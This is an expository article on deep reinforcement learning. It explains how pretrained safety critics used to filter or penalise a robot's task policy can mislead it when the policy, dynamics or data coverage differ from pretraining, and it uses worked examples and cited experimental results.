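# Distribution mismatch between pretrained safety critics and task policies in deep reinforcement learning

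## What a safety critic is and how it is paired with a task policy

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an agent is to fail if it takes a given action in a given situation. A failure is an event the designers want to prevent, such as a walking robot falling over or a robotic hand dropping the cube it is turning. Engineers pair the critic with a task policy, a second learned component that chooses actions to complete a task, and use the critic's estimates to restrict what the policy may do. They often train the critic first, on data from outside the task. Much of the trouble comes from this order, because the task policy then leads the agent into situations and actions that the critic's training data may hardly contain.

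### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step, the environment is in some state s (for a robot, perhaps its joint angles and speeds), and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ and returns a reward r, a number that encodes how well the task is going. The record of one step, (s, a, r, s′), is called a transition. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and the agent usually does not know them. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

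The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The discount factor also roughly determines how far ahead the agent looks. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds.

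A value function gives the expected return from a state, assuming that the agent follows a particular policy from then on. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the same thing with the first action fixed: take a now, follow the policy afterwards. Values at neighbouring steps obey the Bellman equation, under which the value now equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value one step later. Learning algorithms exploit this by nudging each estimate towards a target that contains the algorithm's own estimate for the next state, a trick known as bootstrapping. If there are few states and actions, the estimates fit in a lookup table with one entry per pair. A robot with continuous joint angles has far too many pairs for that, so engineers use a neural network, which produces a number for every pair, including pairs that never occurred in the data. (That is the "deep" in deep reinforcement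 learning.)

The source of the data matters a good deal. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe three kinds of method. On-policy methods update a policy with data it has just gathered. Off-policy methods learn from a replay buffer, which stores transitions from all earlier versions of the policy. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset produced by another policy, with no further contact with the environment until training is over.

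### From reward to risk

To get from an ordinary value function to a safety value function, replace the reward with a failure indicator c, which is 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise. The indicator demands little of the designers. As Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, observe, it is hard to write down in advance all the conditions that lead a robot to fall, and easy to tell that it has fallen. The safety value then satisfies its own Bellman equation:

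Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

The left side is the risk of taking action a in state s. If s is a failure, c is 1, so the term multiplied by (1 − c) is zero, the risk is 1, and the episode ends. If s is not a failure, the risk is γ times the average risk one step later. E denotes that average, taken over the next states s′ that the dynamics may produce and the next actions a′ that the policy may choose there. This γ is set separately from the one in the task's return.

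Since an episode ends at its first failure, the value counts at most one failure and stays between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, it is exactly the probability of ever failing, as *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) notes. With a smaller γ, it is lower, sometimes by a lot. At γ = 0.9, a failure certain to happen in 20 steps has a value of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and would pass as safe under a threshold of 0.2. So keeping the discounted value below a threshold does not keep the probability of failure below that threshold.

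The exact solution of the equation is the safety value function, and a safety critic is an estimate of it. Engineers usually fit the critic by taking recorded transitions, computing the right-hand side using the critic's current prediction for the next state, and adjusting the critic to reduce the squared difference between the two sides.

In the equation, physics determines s′, but a′ comes from whichever policy acts at the next step. An action therefore has no defined risk until that policy is specified. Suppose a walking robot puts one foot at the edge of a stair, and anything other than stepping back ends in a fall. A cautious policy steps back 99 times in 100, and a hurried policy steps back half the time. Ignoring discounting and later hazards, the risk of having put the foot there is 0.01 under the cautious policy and 0.5 under the hurried one, even though the state and action are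 the same.

The training data can determine which policy a safety critic evaluates. *EigenSafe* (2025) fits a safety function using the next actions recorded in a dataset, so the function reflects the safety of the policy that generated the data. Other designers choose the policy deliberately. Thananjeyan and colleagues estimate risk under the combined behaviour of the whole system, while Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, estimate it under a backup policy whose only purpose is to stay safe.

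### Three uses of the estimate

The simplest way to use a safety critic is to reject actions it rates as too risky. The designers fix a risk threshold, and the agent draws an action from the task policy. If the critic's risk estimate exceeds the threshold, the agent discards the action and draws again. If every candidate exceeds the threshold, Srinivasan and colleagues have the agent take the one with the lowest estimated risk.

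Designers can instead hand control to a recovery policy, which they train to lower the critic's estimate. If the estimate for the task policy's proposed action is below the threshold, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the recovery policy acts for that step. The agent therefore follows a blend of the two policies, called the executed policy. As a result, the task policy learns in an environment where proposing a risky action leads to the result of a different one. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder version of the same idea, in which a network changes the proposed action as little as possible while bringing the critic's estimate under the limit.

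The last common use of the critic is to change what the task policy learns without altering the actions it executes. Designers subtract a penalty, equal to the critic's estimate times a weight, from the task policy's objective, so that training steers the policy away from risk. The weight is hard to choose. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small weight can permit violations, a large one can make the policy too cautious, and the standard fix of adjusting the weight automatically during training makes the optimisation unstable. Goodall and Belardinelli draw a similar distinction across safe reinforcement learning, between methods that put safety into the learning objective and methods that modify the agent's actions from outside. Some systems, such as SQRL by Srinivasan and colleagues, both refuse actions and apply a penalty.

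The effect of a wrong estimate depends on how the critic is used. If the critic refuses actions or triggers a handover, a single underestimate of risk can let through an action that breaks the robot. A penalty is averaged over many training samples, so an isolated error may have little effect, but nothing blocks a dangerous action when the agent chooses it.

### Why engineers train the critic first

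Training has two phases. In pretraining, engineers fit the critic on data from a setting where failures are tolerable. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest simulation, a robot that moves slowly, a human standing by, or existing records of car accidents. In the task-learning phase, the task policy starts to learn, and the critic restricts it from the first step. During this phase, engineers may freeze the critic's parameters or keep updating them with the new experience.

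The critic is pretrained because it cannot learn about failure without examples, and failures during task learning are disruptive. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, somebody has to mop up and put the carton back, and the robot gathers no experience until then. Worse accidents damage the robot. Pretraining moves many of these failures to a setting where they cause little delay or damage.

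But to collect data for this purpose in their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues started the agent at various points and steered it straight at the nearest obstacle. This is a sensible way to teach a critic about walls, but a competent task policy moves through a room very differently.

### One distribution in training, another in use

A policy's visitation distribution describes how often the policy reaches each state or each state-action pair. It changes whenever the policy changes, even if the environment stays the same. Coverage is the extent to which the pretraining data contains the states and actions that the executed policy later encounters.

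The critic is trained on one distribution of states, actions and follow-up behaviour, but the agent uses it on another. The problem is to determine when its estimates are still good enough to act on.

With the true safety value function in place of an estimate, the task policy would hardly matter. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a guarantee of this kind. If the backup policy is safe enough from the starting states, and the per-step risk allowances add up to no more than the overall limit, then the shielded agent respects that limit whatever the task policy proposes. The proof assumes that the agent can correctly check each proposed action's risk under the backup policy. Everything hard about the subject sits inside that assumption. Srinivasan and colleagues need something similar for their own safety proof, and they state it openly: the pretraining data must cover the states and actions that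 come up during task learning. (They add that they assume this for the analysis and not for their experiments.)

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives an example of this mismatch in which a robot has to handle a bag. The critic learns from a replay buffer filled by a safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. It therefore estimates well how far the safety policy can keep from failure, but it then has to score task actions, such as dragging the bag across the table, that the buffer hardly contains.

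Such a gap can have two causes, which *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists as separate challenges. One is distribution shift, where the policy of interest induces a different distribution from the one that produced the data. The other is limited coverage, where the data includes few or no samples from parts of the space. A dataset can contain every relevant state-action pair but in the wrong proportions.

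A critic can make two kinds of error about an action near the threshold. In a false-safe error, it approves an action whose true risk is above the threshold, and in a false-unsafe error, it rejects one whose true risk is below. False-safe errors cause accidents, while false-unsafe errors make robots slow or useless. False-safe errors also tend to show up in the agent's data, because the agent takes the action, sometimes fails, and records the failure. After a false-unsafe error, the agent never takes the rejected action, so it collects no data that could reveal the mistake, which can persist even if engineers keep updating the critic.

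Not all of a learned critic's errors come from the mismatch. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) attributes them to poor generalisation on familiar states as well as unfamiliar ones. The practical harm from an imperfect critic can also be small. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), which covers two simulated navigation tasks, a valid filter that checked actions by rolling out their consequences allowed no violations. A filter that relied on approximate values allowed some, but far fewer than the comparison methods.

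### A change of policy and a change of dynamics

The safety Bellman equation averages over the next state s′ and the next action a′, and the distribution of each can change independently after the critic is trained. As the task policy learns, it chooses different a′, and the agent queries the critic on different states and actions, even though the dynamics stay the same. When the dynamics change, because the floor is wet or a motor has worn down, the same action in the same state leads to a different s′, even if the policy has not changed.

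Many papers use "distributional shift" both for a change in the mechanisms that generate the interaction, such as the dynamics or the sensors, and for a coverage gap that arises only because the policy has learned something new. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, want to reserve the term for changes in the mechanisms and treat the coverage gap as a consequence of learning.

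The task and the dynamics can change at the same time. Srinivasan and colleagues pretrained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then trained it to walk at 0.4. In one variant, they also increased the friction of its feet. The higher speed requires different behaviour and leads to different states, while the added friction changes the effect of each footstep. Either change could therefore cause a critic's errors in that variant.

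A change in dynamics can also mislead a critic, even when the policy stays the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a critic that scores only states, so it needs a nominal dynamics model to predict the state an action will lead to. In a test under altered conditions, the predicted safety score fell to about 0.5 for a stretch, while the score of the actual next state stayed close to 1, the safe end of the scale. Training the critic on more data from the new task policy would not have fixed this if the data had been collected under the old dynamics, because every recorded next state s′ would still have been wrong for the altered conditions.

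## When the critic estimates the risk of a different policy

A safety critic estimates the risk of each state and action under one particular policy. If a different policy is now acting, the critic has a target mismatch, and its estimates can mislead the agent even if they are exactly right for the original policy. More data from the original policy does not fix this, because even a perfect lookup table built from a million records of every state and action would still contain the risks under that policy.

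### A ledge and three policies

Suppose an agent in state s can choose the action "forward", which always takes it to a ledge where it can earn some reward. From the ledge, it either steps off, which counts as a failure, or walks back to a place where nothing more can go wrong. Let p be the probability that a policy steps off. With γ = 1, this gives

Q(s, forward) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The designers block any action with an estimated risk above 0.1. At the ledge, a random pretraining policy steps off half the time (p = 0.5), so a critic that has learned this policy's risk perfectly blocks "forward". A careful pretraining policy steps off only one time in fifty (p = 0.02), so an equally accurate critic trained on that policy allows "forward".

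Now a reckless task policy takes over and steps off the ledge nine times in ten. If nothing restrains it there, the true risk of "forward" is 0.9. The random policy's critic still correctly classifies "forward" as unsafe, but its risk estimate is wrong. The careful policy's critic makes a false-safe error and underestimates the risk by a factor of 45.

Only the risk of "forward" differs among the three policies. Once the agent is on the ledge, stepping off has a risk of 1 and walking back has a risk of 0 under all three, because no later choice can change the outcome. Target mismatch can therefore distort an estimate only where the danger depends on the agent's later choices.

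### Checking every action, or only some

For this reason, the careful policy's critic can still protect the reckless agent, provided the agent checks every action. The critic approves "forward". At the ledge, the task policy proposes stepping off, the critic gives a risk of 1, and the agent discards the proposal and draws again until it gets "walk back". The executed policy never steps off, so the true risk of "forward" is 0, and the estimate of 0.02 was even slightly pessimistic. (With the random policy's critic, the agent is just as safe, but it never reaches the ledge and never earns the reward.)

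If the agent consults the critic only at s, the true risk is 0.9 against a predicted 0.02. If it checks on a fraction q of its visits to the ledge, the risk is 0.9 × (1 − q), so it must check on eight out of nine visits to bring the risk down to 0.1.

The same gap appears if the critic only adds a penalty to the task policy's objective, at least until training has made the policy less risky.

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) compared the two uses on a simulated robot that had to navigate around obstacles. In some runs, a recovery policy replaced risky actions. In others, the task policy merely earned extra reward for proposing actions like the recovery policy's when the risk was high. The extra reward alone gradually made the robot safer than an unconstrained one, but only replacing risky actions kept it safe throughout training.

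The trained task policies were also tested with the replacements switched off. The unconstrained policy had an average cost of 15.84, where cost measures time in unsafe states. The policy trained with replacements alone averaged 8.0, and the two trained with both replacements and extra reward averaged 4.32 and 5.8. So a task policy trained with replacements can still be fairly dangerous without them.

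Thananjeyan and colleagues found related evidence with a surgical robot that used camera images to steer around obstacles. They gave their recovery-policy method and a penalty-only method the same pretrained critic design and data. Their method achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. But they ran each method only three times, and the penalty-only method had no separate recovery policy, so the result can't be attributed to action checking alone.

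### When no safe action is left

Checking every action worked because there was still a safe action on the ledge. If the ledge is icy and even walking back ends in a fall with probability 0.3, the risk of "forward" becomes p + (1 − p) × 0.3.

| Policy acting at the ledge | Risk of "forward", dry ledge | Risk of "forward", icy ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Safest possible (p = 0) | 0 | 0.30 |
| Careful (p = 0.02) | 0.02 | 0.31 |
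| Random (p = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Reckless (p = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.93 |

A check at the ledge now comes too late, because both actions exceed the threshold. The agent must then choose the least bad option. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows every action within a small margin of the safest one available. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) always uses a relative standard, treating an action as unsafe if its probability of staying safe is too far below the best available. On the icy ledge, either rule with a small margin sends the agent back over the ice, and it falls three times in ten.

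Something similar may have happened in Thananjeyan and colleagues' experiments. In most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had predicted the danger, but the recovery policy could not escape it, either because no safe action remained or because it had not learned to find one.

On the icy ledge, then, the critic has to refuse "forward" at s. The figure of 0.3 is the action's minimum achievable risk, which is the lowest risk that any policy could achieve after taking it. To compute it, replace the average over next actions in the safety Bellman equation with a minimum:

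Q*(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[min over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

An action's minimum achievable risk depends on the dynamics and on what counts as a failure, not on the task policy. If this minimum is above the threshold, the action is too dangerous for any task. On the icy ledge, the risk of "forward" exceeds the threshold of 0.1 under every policy in the table, so an exact critic for any of them would reject it, provided the critic had learned about the ice.

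Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, study the extreme case, a dead end, from which every policy leads to failure. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle for its speed will hit it however hard the driver brakes. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that a dead end leads to failure within H steps. The discounted minimum achievable risk is then 0 in a safe state and at least γ^(H−1) in a dead end. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the risk in a dead end is at least 0.39, so a threshold can easily separate the two kinds of state. The icy ledge is neither safe nor a dead end, because chance decides whether the agent falls.

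### Whose risk should the critic estimate?

Designers can train the critic to estimate risk under one of four main policies: the pretraining policy, the task policy, the executed policy or the safest possible policy. If the chosen policy is more dangerous than the one that actually acts, the critic overestimates risk and tends to make false-unsafe errors, while a safer policy tends to lead to false-safe errors.

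A critic pretrained on another policy's data can overestimate or underestimate the task policy's risk. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that if the data includes a random policy from early in training, even a cautious action can look unsafe because reckless actions follow it. Data from a careful demonstrator can make a risky action look safer than it would be under the task policy.

Overestimating risk can also trap a robot. Wang and colleagues describe one that moves back and forth at the edge of the region where its recovery policy takes over. The task policy moves the robot toward a target behind an obstacle, the recovery policy moves it back, and it can remain stuck even after training has converged.

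Yet they deliberately used a random policy's critic, and in their tests it brought more reward and less cost than the critic of a policy trained directly to avoid failure. They attribute this to the random policy's estimated risk falling evenly with distance from an obstacle, which the cautious policy's did not. The result comes from one navigation environment, and poor fitting of the cautious policy's critic could explain it. Still, it is a reason not to choose the target on theory alone, since a pessimistic target that a network learns well may work better than a theoretically better one that it learns badly.

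Early in training, the task policy is a poor choice for the critic to evaluate because it still performs badly. In their paper on dead ends, Zhang and colleagues compare it to a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times, decides that they are very dangerous, and stops practising on them. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the beginner could have kept practising. Later, the critic can instead underestimate risk if the task policy has learned to take more risks since the critic's last update and nothing filters its actions. If a filter is in place, the critic usually overestimates risk because it counts dangerous actions that the agent will never execute. On the dry ledge, it estimates the risk at 0.9, while the executed policy's risk is 0.

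The executed policy is the natural one for the critic to evaluate, since its risk is what the agent faces. But the executed policy changes whenever the task policy, the recovery policy or the critic changes, and an outdated estimate can be too high or too low.

Researchers sometimes disagree about which policy a critic evaluates. Thananjeyan and colleagues define their critic for the executed policy. Zhang and colleagues criticise it as a critic of the task policy, and Goodall and Belardinelli describe it once in each way. The difference matters because the criticism that the critic rejects too many actions is much stronger if it evaluates an untrained task policy.

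A critic for the safest possible policy estimates the minimum achievable risk. No policy can have a lower true risk, so if the critic is exact, all its errors about other policies are false-safe. Zhang and colleagues use the same inequality to prove that this critic permits every policy that the task policy's critic would permit, and possibly more.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) rates each action by its minimum risk, which assumes the best decision in every later state. It also mentions a more conservative alternative that assumes the worst decision in every later state. The minimum and maximum risks of "forward" are 0 and 1 on the dry ledge, and 0.3 and 1 on the icy one. The risk under any policy lies between these two values, so when they are close, the critic's estimate depends little on which policy it evaluates.

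### Backup policies and repeated risks

In practice, the safest possible policy is unknown, so designers use a trained backup policy instead. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) encountered the false-safe errors this can cause. They trained simulated legged robots with a task policy for walking and a protective policy for staying upright, and needed a rule for switching between them. The protective policy's value function is an unreliable guide for switching because its estimates are based on the protective policy acting next. A state that this policy can handle may become unsafe after a single action from the task policy.

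On the dry ledge, the careful protective policy has a risk of 0.02, so a switch based on that number would give control to the reckless task policy when doing so is dangerous. Yu and colleagues instead trained an estimator of the risk of taking one step with the task policy and then following the protective policy. On the ledge, this estimate is 0.9, so the protective policy stays in control.

The risk estimate no longer holds if the task policy, rather than the backup policy, chooses the next action. Suppose the task policy proposes an action that has a 0.1 chance of immediate failure, after which the backup policy would be perfectly safe. The estimated risk is 0.1, and the agent accepts the action. At the next step, the task policy proposes the same action, and the agent accepts it again. After ten steps, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, even though the agent checked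 every action and every estimate was correct for an immediate switch to the backup policy.

This is why Goodall and Belardinelli cap the sum of the per-step risk allowances. The simplest scheme divides the overall limit evenly, which would give each of the ten steps an allowance of 0.01. They consider this usually too conservative and suggest keeping a running budget, from which the agent subtracts only the immediate risk of each step. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, however, ignores the risk that the agent has already run, to make the computation tractable.

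### The critic shapes the policy it evaluates

Estimating the executed policy's risk would avoid these false assumptions about which policy acts next, but it is circular. The critic's estimates determine which actions the agent replaces, so they help determine the executed policy. Changing the critic can therefore change the risk it is supposed to estimate.

Srinivasan and colleagues let the critic and the filtered policy depend on each other during training. They filter the policy's actions with the current critic, collect data, update the critic on that data, and repeat. Since the filter also restricts later actions, the critic no longer rates a cautious action as dangerous on account of reckless ones that would follow it.

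If the critic is an exact table of values and the number of steps is fixed, one can resolve the circularity by working backwards. The risk of the last action doesn't depend on any later choices, so its value is fixed. That value determines what the filter does at the last step, which fixes the values one step earlier. This method doesn't work if the agent can keep returning to the same state, because more than one critic may then be correct.

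Suppose an agent is on a dry patch surrounded by ice. The task policy always proposes standing still, which is harmless. The recovery policy always walks off across the ice and falls with probability 0.3. If the critic assigns standing still a risk of 0, it approves the action at every step, so the agent never moves and the true risk is 0. If the critic instead assigns a risk of 0.3, it rejects standing still, and the recovery policy walks onto the ice. The true risk of standing still for one step and then following this executed policy is 0.3, so this estimate is also correct.

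Each of the two critics satisfies the safety Bellman equation for the policy it leads to, and pretraining may determine which one the agent ends up with. More experience would not correct the pessimistic critic, because the agent would keep falling at the rate it predicts.

Goodall and Belardinelli argue that a critic for the executed policy may approve only some of the behaviour that could be safe, which leads to unnecessary interventions. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered environment keeps changing while the task policy learns in it, sometimes within a single episode, and that this is hard to analyse. Their informal argument that the task policy can still improve assumes that the filter and recovery policy stop changing after pretraining. If the critic instead estimates the risk of a fixed backup policy, its approvals do not change the policy it evaluates.

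## When the critic was trained on different states: tables and neural networks

A fixed backup policy gives the critic a stable quantity to estimate, but the critic still has to learn it from data. A coverage mismatch occurs when engineers train the critic mostly on one set of states and actions and the agent then queries it on another. With a lookup table, this mostly means that the engineers need more data. A neural network can stay wrong no matter how much data they collect from the original source, and its output doesn't show which estimates are wrong.

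### Why a table tolerates the wrong mix of data

In a table, updating one entry does not change the others. If an action causes an immediate failure one time in ten, the failure rate in the data is typically within 0.03 of the true rate after 100 visits, and within 0.003 after 10,000. This holds whether those 10,000 visits make up most of the dataset or a thousandth of it. The mix of data affects how quickly each entry becomes accurate, but not the value it approaches.

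When consequences are delayed, the algorithm moves each entry a fraction α of the way towards a bootstrapped target. The entries converge to the right values if every state-action pair is visited infinitely often and the step sizes α shrink at a suitable rate. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that an entry can move away from any bad starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that sampling noise dies away. Setting α = 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both conditions. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) give the equivalent condition for stored data, which is that every possible transition must have a nonzero chance of being drawn from the buffer.

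Goodall and Belardinelli use these conditions to prove that the tables in RECREG converge, with the safest possible policy as the critic's target. The proof implies that the shield eventually classifies each state-action pair correctly and continues to do so, though nobody can tell in advance when that will happen.

The agent has to keep visiting every state-action pair, including the dangerous ones that the shield is meant to block, but RECREG updates its safety table only with actions that the agent has executed. This condition is much easier to meet in a simulator during pretraining than on a shielded robot.

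### How many visits a guarantee needs

"Infinitely often" doesn't help in planning an experiment, so Goodall and Belardinelli also derive a finite number. It applies to a version of RECREG that learns a model of the dynamics by counting how often each next state follows each state-action pair. To check a proposed action, it uses the model to compute the probability of failure within H steps if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. The proof assumes that H is large enough to reveal any action whose risk exceeds the allowance.

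Small errors in the model can add up over the H steps. To keep the error in the failure probability below ε′, the proof therefore requires the predicted distribution of next states to be within ε′/H of the true one for every pair. (The distance here is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.) The shield then approves an action only if its estimated risk is at least ε′ below the allowance, so the remaining error cannot cause a false-safe error. Reaching this accuracy takes on the order of

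(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

visits to each pair, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted probability that the model misses the required accuracy.

Suppose there are 100 states and 4 actions, with H = 10, ε′ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The squared term is 40,000. Multiplying it by the number of states gives 4 million, and multiplying that by the logarithm, which is about 9, gives about 36 million. If the unknown constant in the formula is 1, this is the number of visits needed for each state-action pair, or more than 14 billion for all 400 pairs. A more explicit formula in the proof lowers the requirement to about 6.3 million visits per pair, which is still very large for an environment with 100 states.

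The count is so high partly because the guarantee holds for any task policy. The task policy might visit any state, so the engineers have to cover all of them.

In practice, RECREG often works with far less data. In Bridge Crossing, a simulated grid of 400 cells with lava to avoid, both learned versions stayed safe in 99.8 per cent of episodes, against a target of 95 per cent. Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states, was harder. With Goodall and Belardinelli's settings, the formula requires more than 200 trillion visits per pair, but at the speed they report, a run of several hours covers only a few million steps in total.

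| Version of RECREG in Mini Pacman | Episodes without a violation (target 99%) | Average reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true dynamics | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Learns a model of the dynamics | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Learns the risk table directly | 89.4% | 0.912 |

Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such shortfalls to estimation and exploration being difficult in larger state spaces. The table supports this explanation, since the version with the true dynamics met the target in the same game. The version that learned a model came close to the target but rarely collected the food.

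### An entry that nobody has visited

A table can still fail badly on a state-action pair that is missing from the data, because the entry keeps its starting value. For example, if the dry ledge from the previous section had a third action, "hop", which always ends in a fall, a critic whose table starts at zero and whose dataset contains no hops would rate "hop" as perfectly safe.

The error spreads to other entries only through bootstrapping. Suppose the policy hops one time in five and otherwise walks back. The true risk of "forward", which leads to the ledge, is then 0.2, but the table gives 0. An earlier action that leads to "forward" half the time has an error of 0.1. If the policy never hops, every other entry is correct.

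Fujimoto and colleagues derive the general rule that the error at a state-action pair comes from the difference between the recorded and true probabilities of the next states, plus the errors at the pairs that follow, weighted by how likely the policy is to reach them. A policy's values are therefore guaranteed to be exact only if the recorded probabilities are right at every pair the policy visits. One recorded transition per pair is enough in a deterministic environment, but a random environment may require infinitely many.

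A critic for the minimum achievable risk is more vulnerable to a missing entry, because its Bellman equation takes the lowest value among the next actions. On the icy ledge, where walking back has a risk of 0.3, the false zero for "hop" becomes the minimum. The table then gives "forward" a risk of 0 instead of 0.3, so the critic approves it. A critic that averages over a policy's actions would have passed back only a fifth of the error at "hop".

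But the engineers can find this mistake before it hurts anyone, because the visit count for "hop" is zero. They can then refuse the action or collect data on it.

### What changes with a neural network

When engineers fit a network critic with parameters θ to its bootstrapped targets, they minimise an average over the whole dataset:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ (target − Qθ(s, a))²

The sum runs over the N transitions in the dataset, so a pair that appears a thousand times has a thousand times the weight of a pair that appears once. In a table, these weights don't matter in the long run, because each entry can reach its own best value. A network uses the same parameters for all pairs, so a change that improves one estimate can make another worse, and training favours the pairs with the most data.

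In an extreme case, the network can only give two pairs the same estimate. One has a risk of 0 and makes up 99 per cent of the data, and the other has a risk of 1 and makes up the remaining 1 per cent. The loss is lowest when the estimate is 0.01, and more data in the same proportions will not change that. With a 60–40 split, the estimate would be 0.4, and the critic would reject both pairs. Real networks can distinguish most pairs, so the effect is usually milder. Engineers can reweight the loss to match the new policy's visits, but as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, reweighting cannot help with pairs that are missing from the data.

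When a neural network estimates the value of a state-action pair unlike those in its training data, the estimate can be wrong but look like any other. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error. Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus measured it with a simulated running robot in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a new value network on data from a skilled policy, then compared its values for that policy's actions with its values for altered versions of those actions. On average, the skilled policy's action ranked at only the 52nd percentile, so the network barely distinguished it from the alternatives. The skilled policy's original value network, which had learned from a much wider range of actions, ranked it at the 95th percentile.

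These networks estimate reward rather than risk, but the lesson probably applies to safety critics too. Data from a careful demonstrator contains few of the mistakes that a critic must detect, even if it covers the right states.

Wexler and colleagues also froze the new network, updated the policy and let it act. In the states the updated policy reached, the network's output moved back towards the random values it had produced before training. If a frozen safety critic does the same, its estimate in an unfamiliar state is largely unrelated to the danger there, and may be above or below the threshold.

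Extrapolation can also corrupt estimates for state-action pairs that the data covers well. During pretraining, the next state s′ comes from the dataset, but the next action a′ usually comes from the policy under evaluation, which may choose an action that the dataset doesn't include for s′. Training then uses the network's extrapolated estimate for (s′, a′) in the target for (s, a).

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time from the same transitions with the same algorithm, but only one chose the actions. The other performed much worse in every run, and its value estimates diverged. In another experiment, an agent that learned from a million of an expert's transitions soon preferred actions the expert had never taken, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement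 Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar instability on Atari games when the data came from a single policy and had little variety.

A safety critic is less prone to runaway growth because engineers can limit its output to the range from 0 to 1, but it can still estimate the risk of a deadly action at only 0.05.

A network can also forget if training continues on new data. Suppose engineers keep updating a walking robot's critic during a week when the robot walks only on flat floors. The updates change parameters that the critic also uses for stairs, so its estimates for stairs may get worse. A table's entries for stairs would stay the same.

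Shared parameters also have a large advantage because they let a network make accurate estimates for state-action pairs it has never encountered. A critic that has learned about fast driving near walls in fifty rooms may well give good estimates in a fifty-first, where a table would have only its initial values.

### Evidence from pretrained cost critics

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) directly tested critics from safe reinforcement learning in *MARVEL*. These critics estimate the total safety cost a policy will incur, rather than its probability of failure. The researchers pretrained the critics on a fixed dataset, then compared their estimates with the costs of actual runs using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates rank the cases in the same order as the actual costs and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

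| Simulated task and starting point | After pretraining | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| BallCircle, pair from the dataset | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| BallCircle, random pair | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| CarRun, pair from the dataset | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| CarRun, random pair | −0.24 | 0.13 |

Three of the four rankings from pretrained critics were worse than a random order. Poor coverage cannot be the only reason, because the critics did badly even when runs started from state-action pairs in the dataset. Chen and colleagues give two other causes. The first is that the pretraining method deliberately raised the cost estimates of unfamiliar actions. The second is that most of the recorded pairs had no cost at all, which led the critic to predict very low costs for familiar behaviour.

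Refitting the critics on the same dataset without the penalty on unfamiliar actions improved the rankings in all four cases. The estimates were still much better for runs that started from recorded pairs than for runs that started at random. Both sets of runs used the same policy, so this remaining gap looks like a real coverage mismatch.

### Measuring the mismatch

Let μ(s, a) be the share of the pretraining data that a pair makes up, and d(s, a) its share of the executed policy's visits. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) defines a standard measure of the mismatch, the concentrability coefficient, as the largest ratio between the two:

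C = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

If C is 40, the executed policy visits some pair 40 times as often as the data would suggest, and no pair has a higher ratio. Write e(s, a) for the size of the critic's error at a pair. The average error during task learning is then

Σ d · e = Σ (d/μ) · μ · e ≤ C · Σ μ · e

so it is at most C times the average error on the pretraining data.

Suppose the pretraining data falls into two regions. Region A has 99 per cent of the data and a mean error of 0.01, and region B has 1 per cent and a mean error of 0.5. The average error is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.015, which looks good. Testing the critic on held-out pretraining data would give about the same figure, because that data has the same proportions. Now suppose a task policy spends 40 per cent of its time in region B. Even if the critic's estimates and the mean error within each region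 stay the same, the average error rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.206, almost 14 times as high.

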